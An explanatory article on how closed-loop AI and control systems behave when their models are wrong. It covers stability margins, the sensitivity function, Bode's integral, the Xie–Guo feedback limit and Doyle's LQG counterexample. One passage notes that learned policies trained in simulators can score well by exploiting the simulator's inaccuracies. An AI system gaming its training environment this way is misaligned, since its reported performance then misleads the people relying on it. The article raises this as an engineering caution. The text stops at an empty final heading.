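# How closed-loop AI decision systems behave when their model is wrong, and how feedback design keeps them stable

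## What a closed-loop decision system is, and how its model can be wrong

A closed-loop AI decision system senses part of the world, uses a model to choose an action, carries out the action, and senses the result before choosing again. Such a system can do well even when its model is somewhat wrong, because the error shows up in the next reading and the next action can compensate for it. The error can also grow, because each action affects the situation in which the system acts next. Control engineers, who design systems such as thermostats and autopilots, have studied both effects for about a century. "Control" here means steering a process, not supervising an AI system.

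A car's cruise control is an everyday example. It measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle to hold that speed as the slope of the road changes (Murray and Åström, 2019, *Cruise control*). Engineers call the car on its road the *plant*, meaning the part of the world that the system acts on. The speedometer is the *sensor*. The *state* is what you would need to know about the plant now, besides the coming actions and disturbances, to predict what it will do next. For a car on a straight road, that is mostly its speed. The *policy*, which control engineers call a controller, is the rule that turns readings into actions. Its *gain* is how strongly it reacts to a given deviation. If the car is 2 km/h too slow, a controller with a high gain opens the throttle wide, while one with a low gain barely moves it.

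The *model* is the system's representation of how the plant responds to actions, such as how much a car's speed rises when the throttle opens. It may be an equation that the policy uses at every step. Often it is implicit, as when an engineer tunes the gain on one test car or a learning algorithm trains the policy in a simulator, which builds in the assumption that every car behaves like the test car or the simulated one. *Model error* is any difference between the response the model predicts and the plant's actual response. If the car is towing a trailer, the model is wrong because the same throttle yields less acceleration. The cruise control has no information about the trailer, but it opens the throttle further because the speedometer shows that the car is still below the set speed.

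### The systems in question

Robots and self-driving vehicles fit this description, but a closed-loop system does not need a moving body. The criterion in *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) is whether a system connects observations, decisions and physical consequences. Its examples include a traffic system that estimates congestion, changes the signal timings and then checks the resulting flow, and a learned policy that controls the magnets shaping the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. Heating and ventilation controls in buildings, power systems and automated laboratories also qualify.

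In some loops the plant is a population. A scoring system predicts who will repay a loan or commit another crime, someone acts on the prediction, the action changes what happens to those people, and the outcomes become training data for the next version. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) analyses such systems with the tools of systems theory, after first clarifying the term "negative feedback". One work it cites uses "negative feedback loop" to mean a harmful one, in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so makes reoffending more likely. In engineering, negative feedback is a correction that opposes the deviation, which is usually desirable but does not guarantee that the loop settles.

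The newest closed-loop decision systems are language-model agents, programs in which a language model issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The language model is mostly policy, and its "model" in the control engineer's sense is whatever expectations about the effects of commands it learned in training. Some agents also build an explicit model. *Physical AI* describes one such system, Agentic RSR, in which an agent turns a video of a robot's workspace into a physics simulation and develops a control program by running it there. Of 18 tasks, 10 succeeded in the simulation, but two of those 10 failed on the real robot arms.

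### One variable, with and without feedback

A loop with a single number in it is enough to show why looking again matters. Let x(t) be the deviation from the target at step t, and u(t) the action:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t), with the policy u(t) = −k x(t).

Without any action, the deviation grows by 20 percent each step, like the tilt of a broomstick balanced on a palm. The number b is the effect of one unit of action. The model assumes that b is 1, so a gain of k = 1.2 looks ideal because the action would eliminate the deviation in one step. Suppose the true b is 0.9, so every action has 10 percent less effect than the model predicts.

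*Open loop* means acting on a plan without looking at the results. Starting from x = 1, the plan is to push once by −1.2 and then do nothing, because the model predicts that nothing will be left to correct. The push actually leaves 1.2 − 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.12, which then grows by 20 percent a step. *Closed loop* means choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. The first push still leaves 0.12, but the policy then pushes by −0.144, which leaves 0.0144. Each step multiplies the deviation by 0.12.

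| Step | No action | Plan fixed in advance | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.62 | practically 0 |
| 20 | 38 | 3.8 | practically 0 |

By step 13, the deviation under the fixed plan is larger than it was at the start. Reducing the model error tenfold, so that the true b is 0.99, delays this only until step 26. Even with a perfect model, the fixed plan would let a disturbance of 0.01 at step 1 grow to 0.32 by step 20. The closed loop removes the disturbance along with the rest of the deviation, even with the less accurate model.

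The contrast also appears in pure forecasting. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studies language models that extend a time series by feeding their own forecasts back in as input. In the one-variable case, each step multiplies the existing error by some factor A. Correcting each new forecast by the current error changes the factor to A − 1, so an error that would have grown by 20% per step (A = 1.2) instead shrinks by 80%. This is an idealisation, because knowing the current error takes fresh observations of the real series. The correction can also make things worse. When A is close to zero, errors would die out quickly without it, but the correction makes the factor close to −1, so they persist and alternate in sign.

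*Physical AI* recommends open-loop action where the plant is repeatable, where no measurement is available, or where a manoeuvre ends before sensor feedback could arrive. Most working systems combine open-loop and closed-loop control. A robot may compute the forces for a whole movement from its model and use feedback only to correct the remaining error, or it may choose a short sequence of actions at once, called an *action chunk*, and take new measurements only after completing it.

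### Ways for a model to be wrong

The error in the example is a **wrong parameter**, meaning that the equation has the right form but one of its numbers is off. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the differences between the simulators robots learn in and the world they work in. It reports that friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure, that some of them change with time, and that errors in them typically make a robot overshoot or undershoot. This kind of error is the easiest to correct. The standard remedy, described in Recht's lecture post *Small World Models*, is to test the system repeatedly and fit the unknown numbers to its responses.

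No such fit can repair **missing dynamics**, where the model leaves out a mechanism. One example is a robot's battery (Aljalbout et al.). A motor's torque depends on its supply voltage, which sags under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely include these effects, so a policy that learned rapid accelerations in simulation gets less torque than it did there when the real robot is working at its limit.

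Missing dynamics can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) simulates a joint of a wearable robot whose deviation x becomes 1.05x + 0.15x³ in the next step, before any control or noise, and treats the cubic term as unmodeled. At a deviation of 0.1 radians, the cubic term adds a negligible 0.00015. At 2 radians it adds 1.2, and the deviation grows by 65 percent in a step instead of 5. A linear model fitted to data from near the resting position would be very accurate there but would dangerously underestimate how fast larger deviations grow.

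An **ignored delay**, even a short one, can make a stable loop unstable. Suppose that in the one-variable loop each push takes effect one step later than the model assumes, with b still at 0.9. The deviation now runs 1, 1.2, 0.36, −0.86, −1.43, and so on, in swings that grow by about 4 percent a step. The model's error about the strength of a push is the same as before, so the delay alone makes the deviation grow instead of vanish. *Small World Models* singles out delay and noise between the command and the actual action as things a model must capture if it will be used in a closed loop.

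Learned models can also be wrong in **regions without training data**. They are reliable mainly within the range of situations they were trained on, as *Physical AI* notes for learned simulators, and gaps in the data bias their predictions. Demonstrations contain few slips and collisions, so a video model trained on them tends to predict that actions will succeed. A reader's comment under *Small World Models* describes a learned model of a four-legged robot in which the robot walked forward with no control input, probably because it was walking forward in most of the data. The commenter still found the model very useful for control. Engineers call the mismatch between the situations in training and those in use *distribution shift*. A new policy can cause it by steering the plant into states that the old policy never visited.

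Finally, the **world may have changed** since someone fitted the model. Gears wear, joints loosen, temperatures shift, and borrowers learn what a scoring system rewards. These kinds of error overlap, since wear can make a once-correct parameter wrong. The distinction still matters because careful measurement before deployment can correct a wrong friction coefficient but can't correct for next year's wear.

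All five kinds get worse when an optimiser trains the policy against the model. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. *Physical AI* lists several examples, including bodies that pass slightly through each other, spurious forces from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Model error therefore won't average out like random noise, because training steers the policy toward the places where the errors raise its score.

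### Sensor errors and wrong objectives

Sensor error, in which the reading differs from the true state, produces the same visible failures as model error. If a speedometer reads 5 percent high, a cruise control set to 100 km/h will hold the car at about 95, however good its model is, because feedback regulates the reading and not the true speed.

Aljalbout and colleagues formally distinguish a *dynamics gap* from a *perception gap*. The dynamics gap is the difference between the simulated and real next state, given the same current state and action. The perception gap is the difference between the simulated and real sensor reading, given the same state. Studies of robot hands make a similar distinction. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) separates errors in camera-based estimates of an object's position from errors in modelling motors and contact. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026)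 adds that simulated motion can look right but be physically inconsistent with a real robot's motion. The distinction matters because either kind of error can make a robot drop a cup, and a better camera will not correct a bad friction model.

A sensor error also has to change a decision before it does any damage, so a thermometer that drifts by half a degree without changing one is harmless. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (2026) uses this distinction in a simulated building. The simulator keeps the true state, so the researchers can compare the controller that works from corrupted readings with a reference controller. They can then see separately whether the reading was wrong, whether the decision differed, and whether the building ended up worse.

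A closed-loop system with the wrong objective can fail even when its model and sensors work well. *Physical AI* describes a robot that controls its gripper's position precisely but crushes a fragile object because nothing in the loop monitors the contact force. A more accurate model wouldn't prevent this, since it would only help the robot reach the wrong target more precisely.

### Three questions about any loop

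A loop with a wrong model can still be *stable*, meaning that small disturbances cause deviations that stay small or die out. A true b of 0.9 was harmless. With a true b of 2, each push does twice what the model predicts, and the same policy multiplies the deviation by −1.2 at every step. Each correction overshoots the target by more than the previous deviation, so the deviation grows as fast as it would with no action, but with alternating sign. The limit of stability lies somewhere between 0.9 and 2, and engineers call the distance to such a limit a stability margin.

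A stable loop can still perform poorly. With a true b of 0.3, the deviation shrinks by only 16 percent a step. If a steady push of 0.1 per step is added, equivalent to a long hill, the loop settles at a deviation of about 0.63, compared with 0.11 when b is 0.9. Some deviation remains in both cases because a policy that reacts only in proportion to the error can supply the steady extra force only while some error is left. *Physical AI* explains this with the example of a robot climbing a slope.

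It is hard to know beforehand whether a model is accurate enough. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of the real dynamics is neither achievable nor necessary, and *Small World Models* acknowledges that it has no clear answer on how much detail is enough. The designer of the one-variable loop has only the model, in which b is 1. When tested on that model, the policy removes every deviation in a single step, whether the true b is 0.9, 0.3 or 2.

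## Stability, and how much model error feedback can absorb

We can calculate how far the true b can be from 1 before the one-variable loop, with its gain of 1.2, fails. We first need to define "fails", because control engineers use several notions of stability, and a loop can satisfy one without satisfying another.

### What counts as stable

The weakest form of stability is a *bounded response*, in which the deviation never exceeds some finite limit. If a loop multiplies its deviation by −1 at every step, a deviation of 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so it stays bounded but never settles. *Return to rest*, which engineers call asymptotic stability, also requires the deviation to shrink to zero once disturbances stop.

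In most real loops disturbances never stop. *Input-to-state stability* therefore limits the deviation by the sum of two terms. One comes from the starting deviation and fades with time. The other depends only on the size of the largest disturbance, and shrinks to zero with it. If the one-variable loop multiplies its deviation by A at each step, and a disturbance of at most W enters at each step, then

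|x(t)| ≤ |A|^t |x(0)| + W / (1 − |A|), provided that |A| is below 1.

With a true b of 0.9, A is 0.12 and the second term is 1.14 W. With a true b of 0.3, A is 0.84 and the term is 6.25 W. Both loops return to rest, but disturbances accumulate more when b is 0.3.

A linear loop that returns to rest when undisturbed is also input-to-state stable, with a bound proportional to W, but a nonlinear loop may not be. For example, the deviation x of the wearable robot's joint from the previous section becomes 1.05x + 0.15x³ at each step, and a policy that cancels the linear part exactly leaves 0.15x³. From a deviation of 2.5, the joint then returns to rest (2.34, 1.93, 1.08, 0.19), but from 2.7 the deviation grows without bound. A steady disturbance of 0.5 per step holds the joint at a harmless 0.52. A steady disturbance of 1.1 carries it from rest to 9.9 in eleven steps, even though the undisturbed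 joint recovers from deviations more than twice as large as 1.1.

None of these definitions requires the system to reach the right target, so the cruise control with the misreading speedometer counts as stable. The resulting error can be larger than the sensor's. For example, if the sensor in the one-variable loop always reads 0.5 too high and b is 0.9, the loop settles at −0.61.

### How wrong b can be

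The policy multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − bk at each step. The deviation dies out if this number lies between −1 and 1, so bk must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. With k = 1.2, the loop is stable for any true b between 1/6 and 11/6.

| True b | Multiplier per step | Steps until 1% of a deviation is left | Resting deviation under a steady push of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | never | grows without limit |
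| 0.3 | 0.84 | 27 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 10 | 0.063 |
| 1.8 | −0.96 | 113 | 0.051 |
| 1.9 | −1.08 | never | swings without limit |

At b = 0.1 the policy is too weak. Each action removes 12 percent of the deviation while the plant adds 20 percent, so the deviation grows steadily. At b = 1.9 the policy overcorrects, as it did at b = 2 in the previous section, so each deviation is followed by one that is 8 percent larger and has the opposite sign. Raising the gain would stabilize the first loop but make the second diverge faster.

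A stable loop near the upper limit performs poorly in a different way from the sluggish one at b = 0.3. At b = 1.8, the resting deviation is almost the smallest that any stable b allows, but the loop takes 113 steps to settle after a shock.

### Gain margin and phase margin

Since only the product bk matters, the same range also gives the loop's *gain margin*: the loop stays stable with a gain up to 1.83 times too high or 6 times too low. MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture for an introductory control course, expresses this margin as a single number r, where the loop tolerates any factor from 1/r to r. By that definition, which the lecture calls slightly unconventional, the margin here is 1.83.

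Plants can also respond late. To analyze this, engineers look at how a sine wave changes when it passes once through the policy and the plant. It comes out larger or smaller and shifted in time, and the *loop transfer function* L gives both changes as one complex number for each frequency. The policy then subtracts the returning wave. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the wave returns at full size but inverted, so subtracting it reproduces the original wave and the oscillation continues indefinitely. A stable loop has to keep L away from −1. Gain margin is the change in size that would bring L to −1, and *phase margin* is the shift, in degrees, that would do so.

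The one-variable loop as modelled has a phase margin of 49 degrees at a period of about 5.5 steps, which is equivalent to a delay of three quarters of a step. This is why ignoring a delay of one whole step destabilised the loop in the previous section, while a 10 percent error in b did no harm.

An argument that the MIT lecture calls the zero exclusion principle explains why margins matter for model error. The true plant can be written as the model times (1 + δ), where δ is the relative error and may vary with frequency. If the model is changed gradually into the true plant, a growing motion can appear only after the loop reaches a point where some motion neither grows nor dies, which requires L = −1 at some frequency. If no error in the allowed set makes L equal −1 at any frequency, the true loop is stable as well. The argument requires that the loop be stable on the model and that the model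 and the true plant have the same number of unstable modes (motions that grow without control), so a good margin does not guarantee stability when the model leaves out an unstable mode.

Some design methods guarantee stability margins. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) picks the gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort. According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), LQR guarantees a phase margin above 60 degrees and a gain margin above 2. The lecture compares policies for a magnet floating under an electromagnet, all with similar peak effort. An LQR policy with its gains tripled has a phase margin slightly above 80 degrees, while a policy that reacts only to the error and its rate of change has less than 30 degrees. The guarantee holds for policies that act continuously in time and measure the full state. It can disappear entirely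 when the state is estimated, as Doyle's counterexample in the next section shows.

### The sensitivity function

Margins measure how close a loop is to instability, while the *sensitivity function*, S = 1/(1 + L), describes how a stable loop affects disturbances. Feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where the magnitude of S is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1.

The one-variable loop makes this concrete. Let b be 1, and let a disturbance d(t) add directly to the deviation, so that the policy reacts to the sum y(t). A line of algebra gives

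y(t+1) = d(t+1) − 1.2 d(t).

A steady disturbance of 1 appears in y as −0.2, so feedback reduces its size by four fifths. A disturbance that alternates between 1 and −1 appears at 2.2 times its size, because the policy always responds to the previous value and so pushes in the wrong direction. The loop suppresses disturbances that take more than about seven steps per cycle and amplifies faster ones.

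The peak of S also indicates the stability margin, because it equals one divided by the shortest distance between L and −1. Designers commonly ask for a peak between 1.3 and 2. The one-variable loop has a peak of 2.2, so it would not meet this requirement, even though its model is exactly right in this example.

A companion function, T = L/(1 + L), gives the loop's response to sensor noise. *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), a lecture from Lund University (LTH), points out that the two functions always add up to 1, so they cannot both be small at the same frequency. A loop that suppresses slow disturbances must therefore also follow slow errors in its sensor. T also measures the loop's exposure to model error.

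### The small-gain theorem

Two systems that feed each other form a stable loop if each is stable on its own and the product of their gains is below 1, where a system's gain is the most it can multiply the size of any possible signal. George Zames proved this result, the *small-gain theorem*, in 1966. For example, if the gains are 0.5 and 1.5, a signal that travels round the loop returns at no more than 0.75 of its original size, then 0.56, and so on, so the total is never more than 4 times the original. The systems may be nonlinear and may change with time.

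The plant in the one-variable loop is unstable on its own, so the theorem does not apply directly to the policy and the plant. Engineers instead apply it to the model error and the loop as it would run on the model, which is stable. The second MIT lecture gives the condition for a relative error of size at most r and any phase, which is that the size of T must stay below 1/r at every frequency. With k = 1.2, T has size 1.2 at every frequency, so the loop tolerates any relative error below 1/1.2, or about 83 percent. For a constant error, that means b can be anywhere between 0.17 and 1.83, the same range found earlier.

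That agreement is a coincidence, and it disappears if the gain is halved to k = 0.6. T then peaks at 1.5, so the test guarantees stability only for errors up to 67 percent, or b between 0.33 and 1.67, although the loop is actually stable for b between 0.33 and 3.67. At b = 2 the policy would remove every deviation in a single step, yet the loop still fails the test. This happens because the test uses only the size of the error. An actuator twice as strong as the model predicts and an actuator that has stopped working are both 100 percent wrong, and the test has to reject both because an unstable plant can't be stabilized without a working actuator. The test is conservative because its guarantee requires so little information about the error. A designer who knows the error's sign or form can usually prove stability for a wider range of errors.

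A small T therefore makes the loop more tolerant of model error. But S and T add up to 1, so where T is close to zero, S is close to 1 and feedback does almost nothing to reduce disturbances. With an unstable plant, T cannot be small everywhere, because it must equal 1 at each unstable mode (*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, 2019).

### Bode's integral, or why suppression has a price

Setting k to 0.4 cuts the amplification of fast disturbances from 2.2 to 1.22, but the loop then no longer reduces steady disturbances at all. For every gain that stabilises this loop, the geometric mean of the size of S over all frequencies is 1.2, the factor by which the plant grows without control. Changing k only changes how the amplification is distributed across frequencies.

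Hendrik Bode found the continuous-time version of this rule in the 1940s. For a stable plant and policy,

∫ ln|S| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

Negative values of ln |S| mean suppression and positive values mean amplification, and for a stable plant the two cancel exactly over all frequencies. For an unstable plant, the integral of ln |S| over positive frequencies equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes, so amplification has to outweigh suppression. Lowering |S| at some frequencies therefore raises it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. The rule holds for linear loops with one sensor and one actuator, where both plant and policy stop responding at high enough frequencies.

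The standard warning about the consequences is *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture Stein gave to control engineers in 1989 that later appeared as an article (Stein, 2003). Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt elsewhere but never gets rid of it. He argues that the designer can't spread the dirt thinly over the infinitely many high frequencies, because the loop would have to respond very precisely over a huge range of frequencies, which no physical system does. Above some frequency, the *available bandwidth*, the hardware bends, lags or saturates in ways that no model captures well, so all the dirt has to fit below it.

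Balancing a stick on the palm is an example. A stick of length ℓ tips over at a rate of √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so short sticks fall faster. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. If the person spreads the amplification evenly below that limit, S equals e^(πp/Ω), where p is the tipping rate and Ω is the bandwidth. At 12.5 radians per second, S is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 3 for half a metre and 12 for ten centimetres. When S is 12, L comes within a twelfth of −1, so a small error in the person's response is enough to drop the stick.

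The same calculation applies to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its nose-up motion grew at up to 6 radians per second in some flight conditions, and its airframe and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. The designers wanted good suppression up to 3 radians per second. By Bode's integral, the logarithm of the unavoidable amplification is (6π + 3)/40, or 0.55, which makes S about 1.75. For a stable aircraft, S would have been 1.08. An S of 1.75 leaves a phase margin of about 35 degrees, below the military specification of 45. Several teams had used automated design tools to look for a better policy, and Stein reports that they recognised the limit only late in the project, after heated arguments. The aircraft flew on a special exemption, and margins measured in flight agreed closely with the calculation. Stein's rule of thumb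 is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

The integral limits the design even when the designer knows the plant perfectly up to the available bandwidth. The amplification makes model error more dangerous, because a high peak in S means the loop's frequency response passes close to −1, which leaves little room for error in the model. Good control is still possible within this limit. If the disturbances that matter are slow, it may be worth amplifying fast ones that rarely occur, and designers usually make this trade.

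S and the margins also assume that the policy's push has no limit. With a limited actuator, feedback can stabilize an unstable plant only near its target. If the largest possible push in the one-variable loop is 1, no policy can recover from a deviation above 5, because the plant then adds more per step than the actuator can remove. Limits on how fast the actuator can move have a similar effect. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, small commands produced an orderly response, but somewhat larger ones drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft diverged. He cites press reports that blamed the same mechanism for the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen fighter prototype, although the official findings were not yet out.

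### The Xie–Guo limit

Bode's integral applies to linear loops, and an AI system is free to use any policy at all, including one that learns as it goes. It is natural to hope that a clever enough policy could cope with any plant. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, proved that it could not, for about the simplest plant on which the question makes sense:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

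The function f is unknown. The disturbance w is bounded, but the policy has no information about the bound. The policy can be any rule that uses the observations so far, with unlimited memory and computation. "Stable" here means only that the state and actions remain bounded.

Whether feedback can keep the plant bounded depends on how steeply f can change. Assume that the responses of two states a distance D apart differ by at most LD + c. L is the *Lipschitz constant* of f (a different quantity from the loop transfer function above), and the constant c allows for jumps of limited size. If L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, a single policy keeps every such plant bounded. If L is at or above that threshold, every policy fails to keep some plant in the class bounded. *Universal Stabilization with Six Records* (Yao, 2026) notes that if the designer starts from a model of f, the policy can cancel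 the modelled part. L then describes only the model's error, so in this setting the threshold is the limit on how much model error feedback can absorb.

The policy that achieves the limit is surprisingly simple. It looks up the past state closest to the present one, assumes that the plant will respond as it did then, cancels that response, and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. In the middle, the next state will have known neighbours on both sides. The danger is a run outward into new territory, where the closest known state is always the previous one. Yao works through the case f(x) = Lx + 1, starting from zero with no disturbance. As long as the run lasts, each state follows from the two before it:

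x(t+1) = (L + ½) x(t) − L x(t−1).

With L = 2, the states are 0, 1, 2.5, 4.25, 5.63 and 5.56, so the run turns back, and from then on the policy has useful neighbours. With L = 3, the states are 0, 1, 3.5, 9.25, 21.9 and 48.8, and the run never turns back. The two cases are separated by L = 3/2 + √2, the value at which the solutions of this equation stop oscillating, which we find by solving a quadratic. Xie and Guo also trace the constant to such an equation, and remark that it is far from obvious why any finite limit should exist.

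A policy that assumes the plant is a line can easily control one with slope 3, since two observations nearly reveal it. The theorem is about the worst function in the class, one that bends away from whatever the policy has inferred. Knowing the form of f therefore changes the limit a great deal. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* covers plants where f is known except for one random coefficient, under random noise. Feedback can then stabilise any such plant whose f grows more slowly than the fourth power of the state. A cubic term like the one in the wearable joint has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the first theorem does not cover it, but feedback can stabilise the plant if only the term's coefficient is unknown.

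Measuring more often also helps. For a continuously running plant that the policy measures only every h seconds, Guo reports that stabilisation is possible if Lh is below 1.39 and impossible in general if it is above 7.53, where L now limits how fast the plant can grow per second. With an L of 10, measuring every 0.13 seconds is enough, but every 0.76 seconds is generally too infrequent. Whether stabilisation is possible between those limits was an open question when he wrote.

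Feedback can absorb much less model error when the next state depends on more variables. If it depends on the last two states, the barrier is about 1.8, according to a formula in Guo's survey. Liu (2026), in the preprint *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends the exact limit to plants with d state variables that all affect one another. The limit is between 1.4 and 2.91 for two variables, below 1.141 for 100, and below 1.02 for 1,000. These plants remain bounded without any control when L is below 1, so feedback adds almost nothing for a plant with 1,000 coupled variables and no known structure. This is consistent with the existence of working robots with many joints, because their designers know a great deal about the structure, while the theorem assumes the policy knows none of it.

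The policy needs little memory in the one-variable case. The original version keeps every observation, and an earlier scheme for discarding some of them has to keep more and more as L approaches the limit. Yao proves that six observations are always enough if the policy deletes an observation whenever its neighbours are close together relative to the range visited so far. In a simulated voltage converter, Yao's policy kept between 2 and 6 observations, while the earlier scheme kept 171 to 190 at its finest setting. The largest voltage error under Yao's policy was comparable to those under two conventional controllers.

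The theorem's conditions also favor the policy in other ways. The sensor reads the state exactly and without delay, the actuator has no limits, and a deviation of a million would still count as bounded. Most importantly, the theorem assumes the effect of an action is known exactly, because u enters the equation with a coefficient of 1. In the one-variable loop that coefficient is b, the one number the model gets wrong, so the 2.91 figure is no evidence that a b of 1.9 is safe.

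## Why prediction accuracy does not settle how the loop behaves

Designers usually know their model's prediction error, which is how far its forecasts are from recorded data, but they rarely know how wrong the model is in the terms that stability margins use. A small prediction error is not enough to show that the loop is safe, because a policy that works on a model with accurate forecasts can still fail on the plant.

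Accurate predictions on a recording do not guarantee that a model will work in a closed loop. The recording contains only the inputs that someone happened to apply, whereas a closed loop generates its own inputs, which can bring out behaviour that barely shows in the recording. A model with terrible forecasts can also be a good basis for a policy, because feedback can hide differences between the model and the real system that are obvious without it.

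### Similar forecasts, different loops

Recht's post *The same but different* gives an example of each failure. In the first, an engineer fits a one-state model to a three-state plant. The two respond almost identically to a steady input, but under negative feedback the model settles while the plant becomes unstable. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through a numerical version from a textbook by Åström and Murray.

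The model is dx/dt = −x + 100u, so a steady input of 1 takes x to 100 within a few seconds. The plant is the same except for two extra lags of 1/40 second each. In a test with this input, the two responses never differ by more than 5 percent of the final value, and ordinary measurement noise would make it very hard to tell which one produced the data. Under the policy u = −x, deviations in the model vanish in a few hundredths of a second, but in the plant x oscillates about seven times a second, and each cycle is 23 percent larger than the last.

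The test response takes seconds, so lags of 1/40 second hardly affect it. With a gain of 1, however, the loop is meant to correct a deviation in about a hundredth of a second, and the lags are long by comparison. With a gain of 0.2, the same plant has a phase margin of 47 degrees and a gain margin above 4. The model was therefore accurate enough for the gentle, low-gain policy but not for the aggressive one. Its prediction error is the same in both cases because it depends only on the model and the data, not on the gain, which the designer chooses later.

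In the opposite example, the plant is dx/dt = +x + 100u. Without feedback, any input makes x grow exponentially, and the model's forecast error soon grows without bound. With u = −x, deviations decay at a rate of 101 per second on the model and 99 per second on the plant, so the two loops are nearly indistinguishable.

Control engineers can measure similarity for feedback purposes with the ν-gap (nu-gap), which runs from 0 to 1. JuliaControl gives a ν-gap of 0.89 for the pair with similar forecasts and 0.02 for the pair with different ones. If a policy stabilises the model with a margin of m, measured on a matching scale, it is guaranteed to stabilise every plant within a ν-gap of m from the model. The policy u = −x has a margin of 0.71 on the model, so the guarantee covers the plant with the opposite sign (0.02) but not the plant with the extra lags (0.89).

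But computing the gap requires knowing the true plant. Recht similarly argues that quantifying uncertainty would have helped the engineer only if he had known which uncertainty mattered. In a later post, *Reticulating Splines*, he argues that a model has to be right in particular places, which designers usually can't know in advance. He also mentions work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion did as well as a more detailed one.

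### Doyle's counterexample

Even when designers account for lags, a policy that is optimal for a correct model may leave no room for error, as John Doyle showed in 1978. LQR keeps its guaranteed margins only if sensors measure every state variable. When some measurements are missing, the standard remedy is a *state estimator*, which combines the readings with the model to infer the plant's present state. The best-known is the Kalman filter, which has the smallest mean squared error of any linear estimator if the model and the assumed noise are right. Feeding its estimates to an LQR policy gives the LQG design, which is optimal for its cost function.

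Doyle's plant has two variables, both unstable:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

Here w is a random disturbance and m is the strength of the actuator, which the model takes to be 1.

When sensors measure both variables, the optimal policy is u = −f (x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and q is the weight the designer puts on deviations relative to effort. The roots of s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 determine how the loop moves, and deviations die out whenever mf is above 2. With q = 1, f is 4.24, so the loop is stable for any m above 0.47, and an actuator that is too strong only adds damping.

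Now let the sensor measure only x₁, with some noise. The estimator runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects both estimated variables by d times the difference between the reading and the copy's prediction. The optimal d is 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The loop now has four variables, two real and two estimated, and the last term of its polynomial is

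1 + (1 − m) d f.

Stability requires this term to be positive. The product of the two gains, df, multiplies the error in m, so m must be below 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, df is 17.9 and the loop fails if the actuator is 5.6 percent stronger than the model assumes. Under the other stability conditions, it also fails if the actuator is 8 percent weaker. A designer who wants faster control or expects larger disturbances raises q or σ, which increases f or d and shrinks the margin further. If both gains are 100, the loop fails when the actuator is just 0.01 percent stronger than assumed. The upper margin cannot exceed 6.25 percent for any choice of weights, because df is never below 16.

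| Design for Doyle's plant | Lowest stable m | Highest stable m | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both variables measured | 0.47 | no limit | 62° |
| Only x₁ measured, optimal estimator | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° |
| Same, estimator designed for disturbances of strength 10⁶ at the actuator | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° |
| Same, strength 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61° |
| Hand-tuned PID controller on x₁ | 0.33 | no limit | 46° |

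The third and fourth rows show the classic remedy, *loop transfer recovery*. In Doyle's plant, w pushes both variables equally, so the optimal estimator corrects both equally. That correction is wrong for an error in the actuator, which pushes only x₂. Loop transfer recovery designs the estimator as if large disturbances entered at the actuator, even though the real ones don't. The estimates then follow the readings much more closely, which restores nearly all the margin. But they are less accurate under the real noise, and more sensor noise reaches the actuator.

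A second sensor, for x₂, would avoid the problem. A PID controller would too, as it reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change without any explicit model. The PID controller in the table tolerates large errors in m, but a delay of 0.08 seconds destabilises it, compared with 0.13 seconds for the optimal design. The counterexample shows that optimality guarantees no margin, though not every LQG design is fragile, so the designer has to check each case.

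Accuracy and robustness also conflict in the estimator alone. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies a stable linear plant with a camera as its sensor. The designer learns the camera's error statistics from a limited set of images, perhaps all taken in clear weather, and those statistics may change when it rains. The paper proves that the estimator with the smallest error under the learned statistics is more sensitive to a change in them than any estimator that gives up some accuracy and gets the most robustness possible in return. At the far end of this trade-off, an estimator that ignores the camera is completely insensitive to the camera's noise but is the least accurate of these estimators.

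### Objective mismatch in learned models

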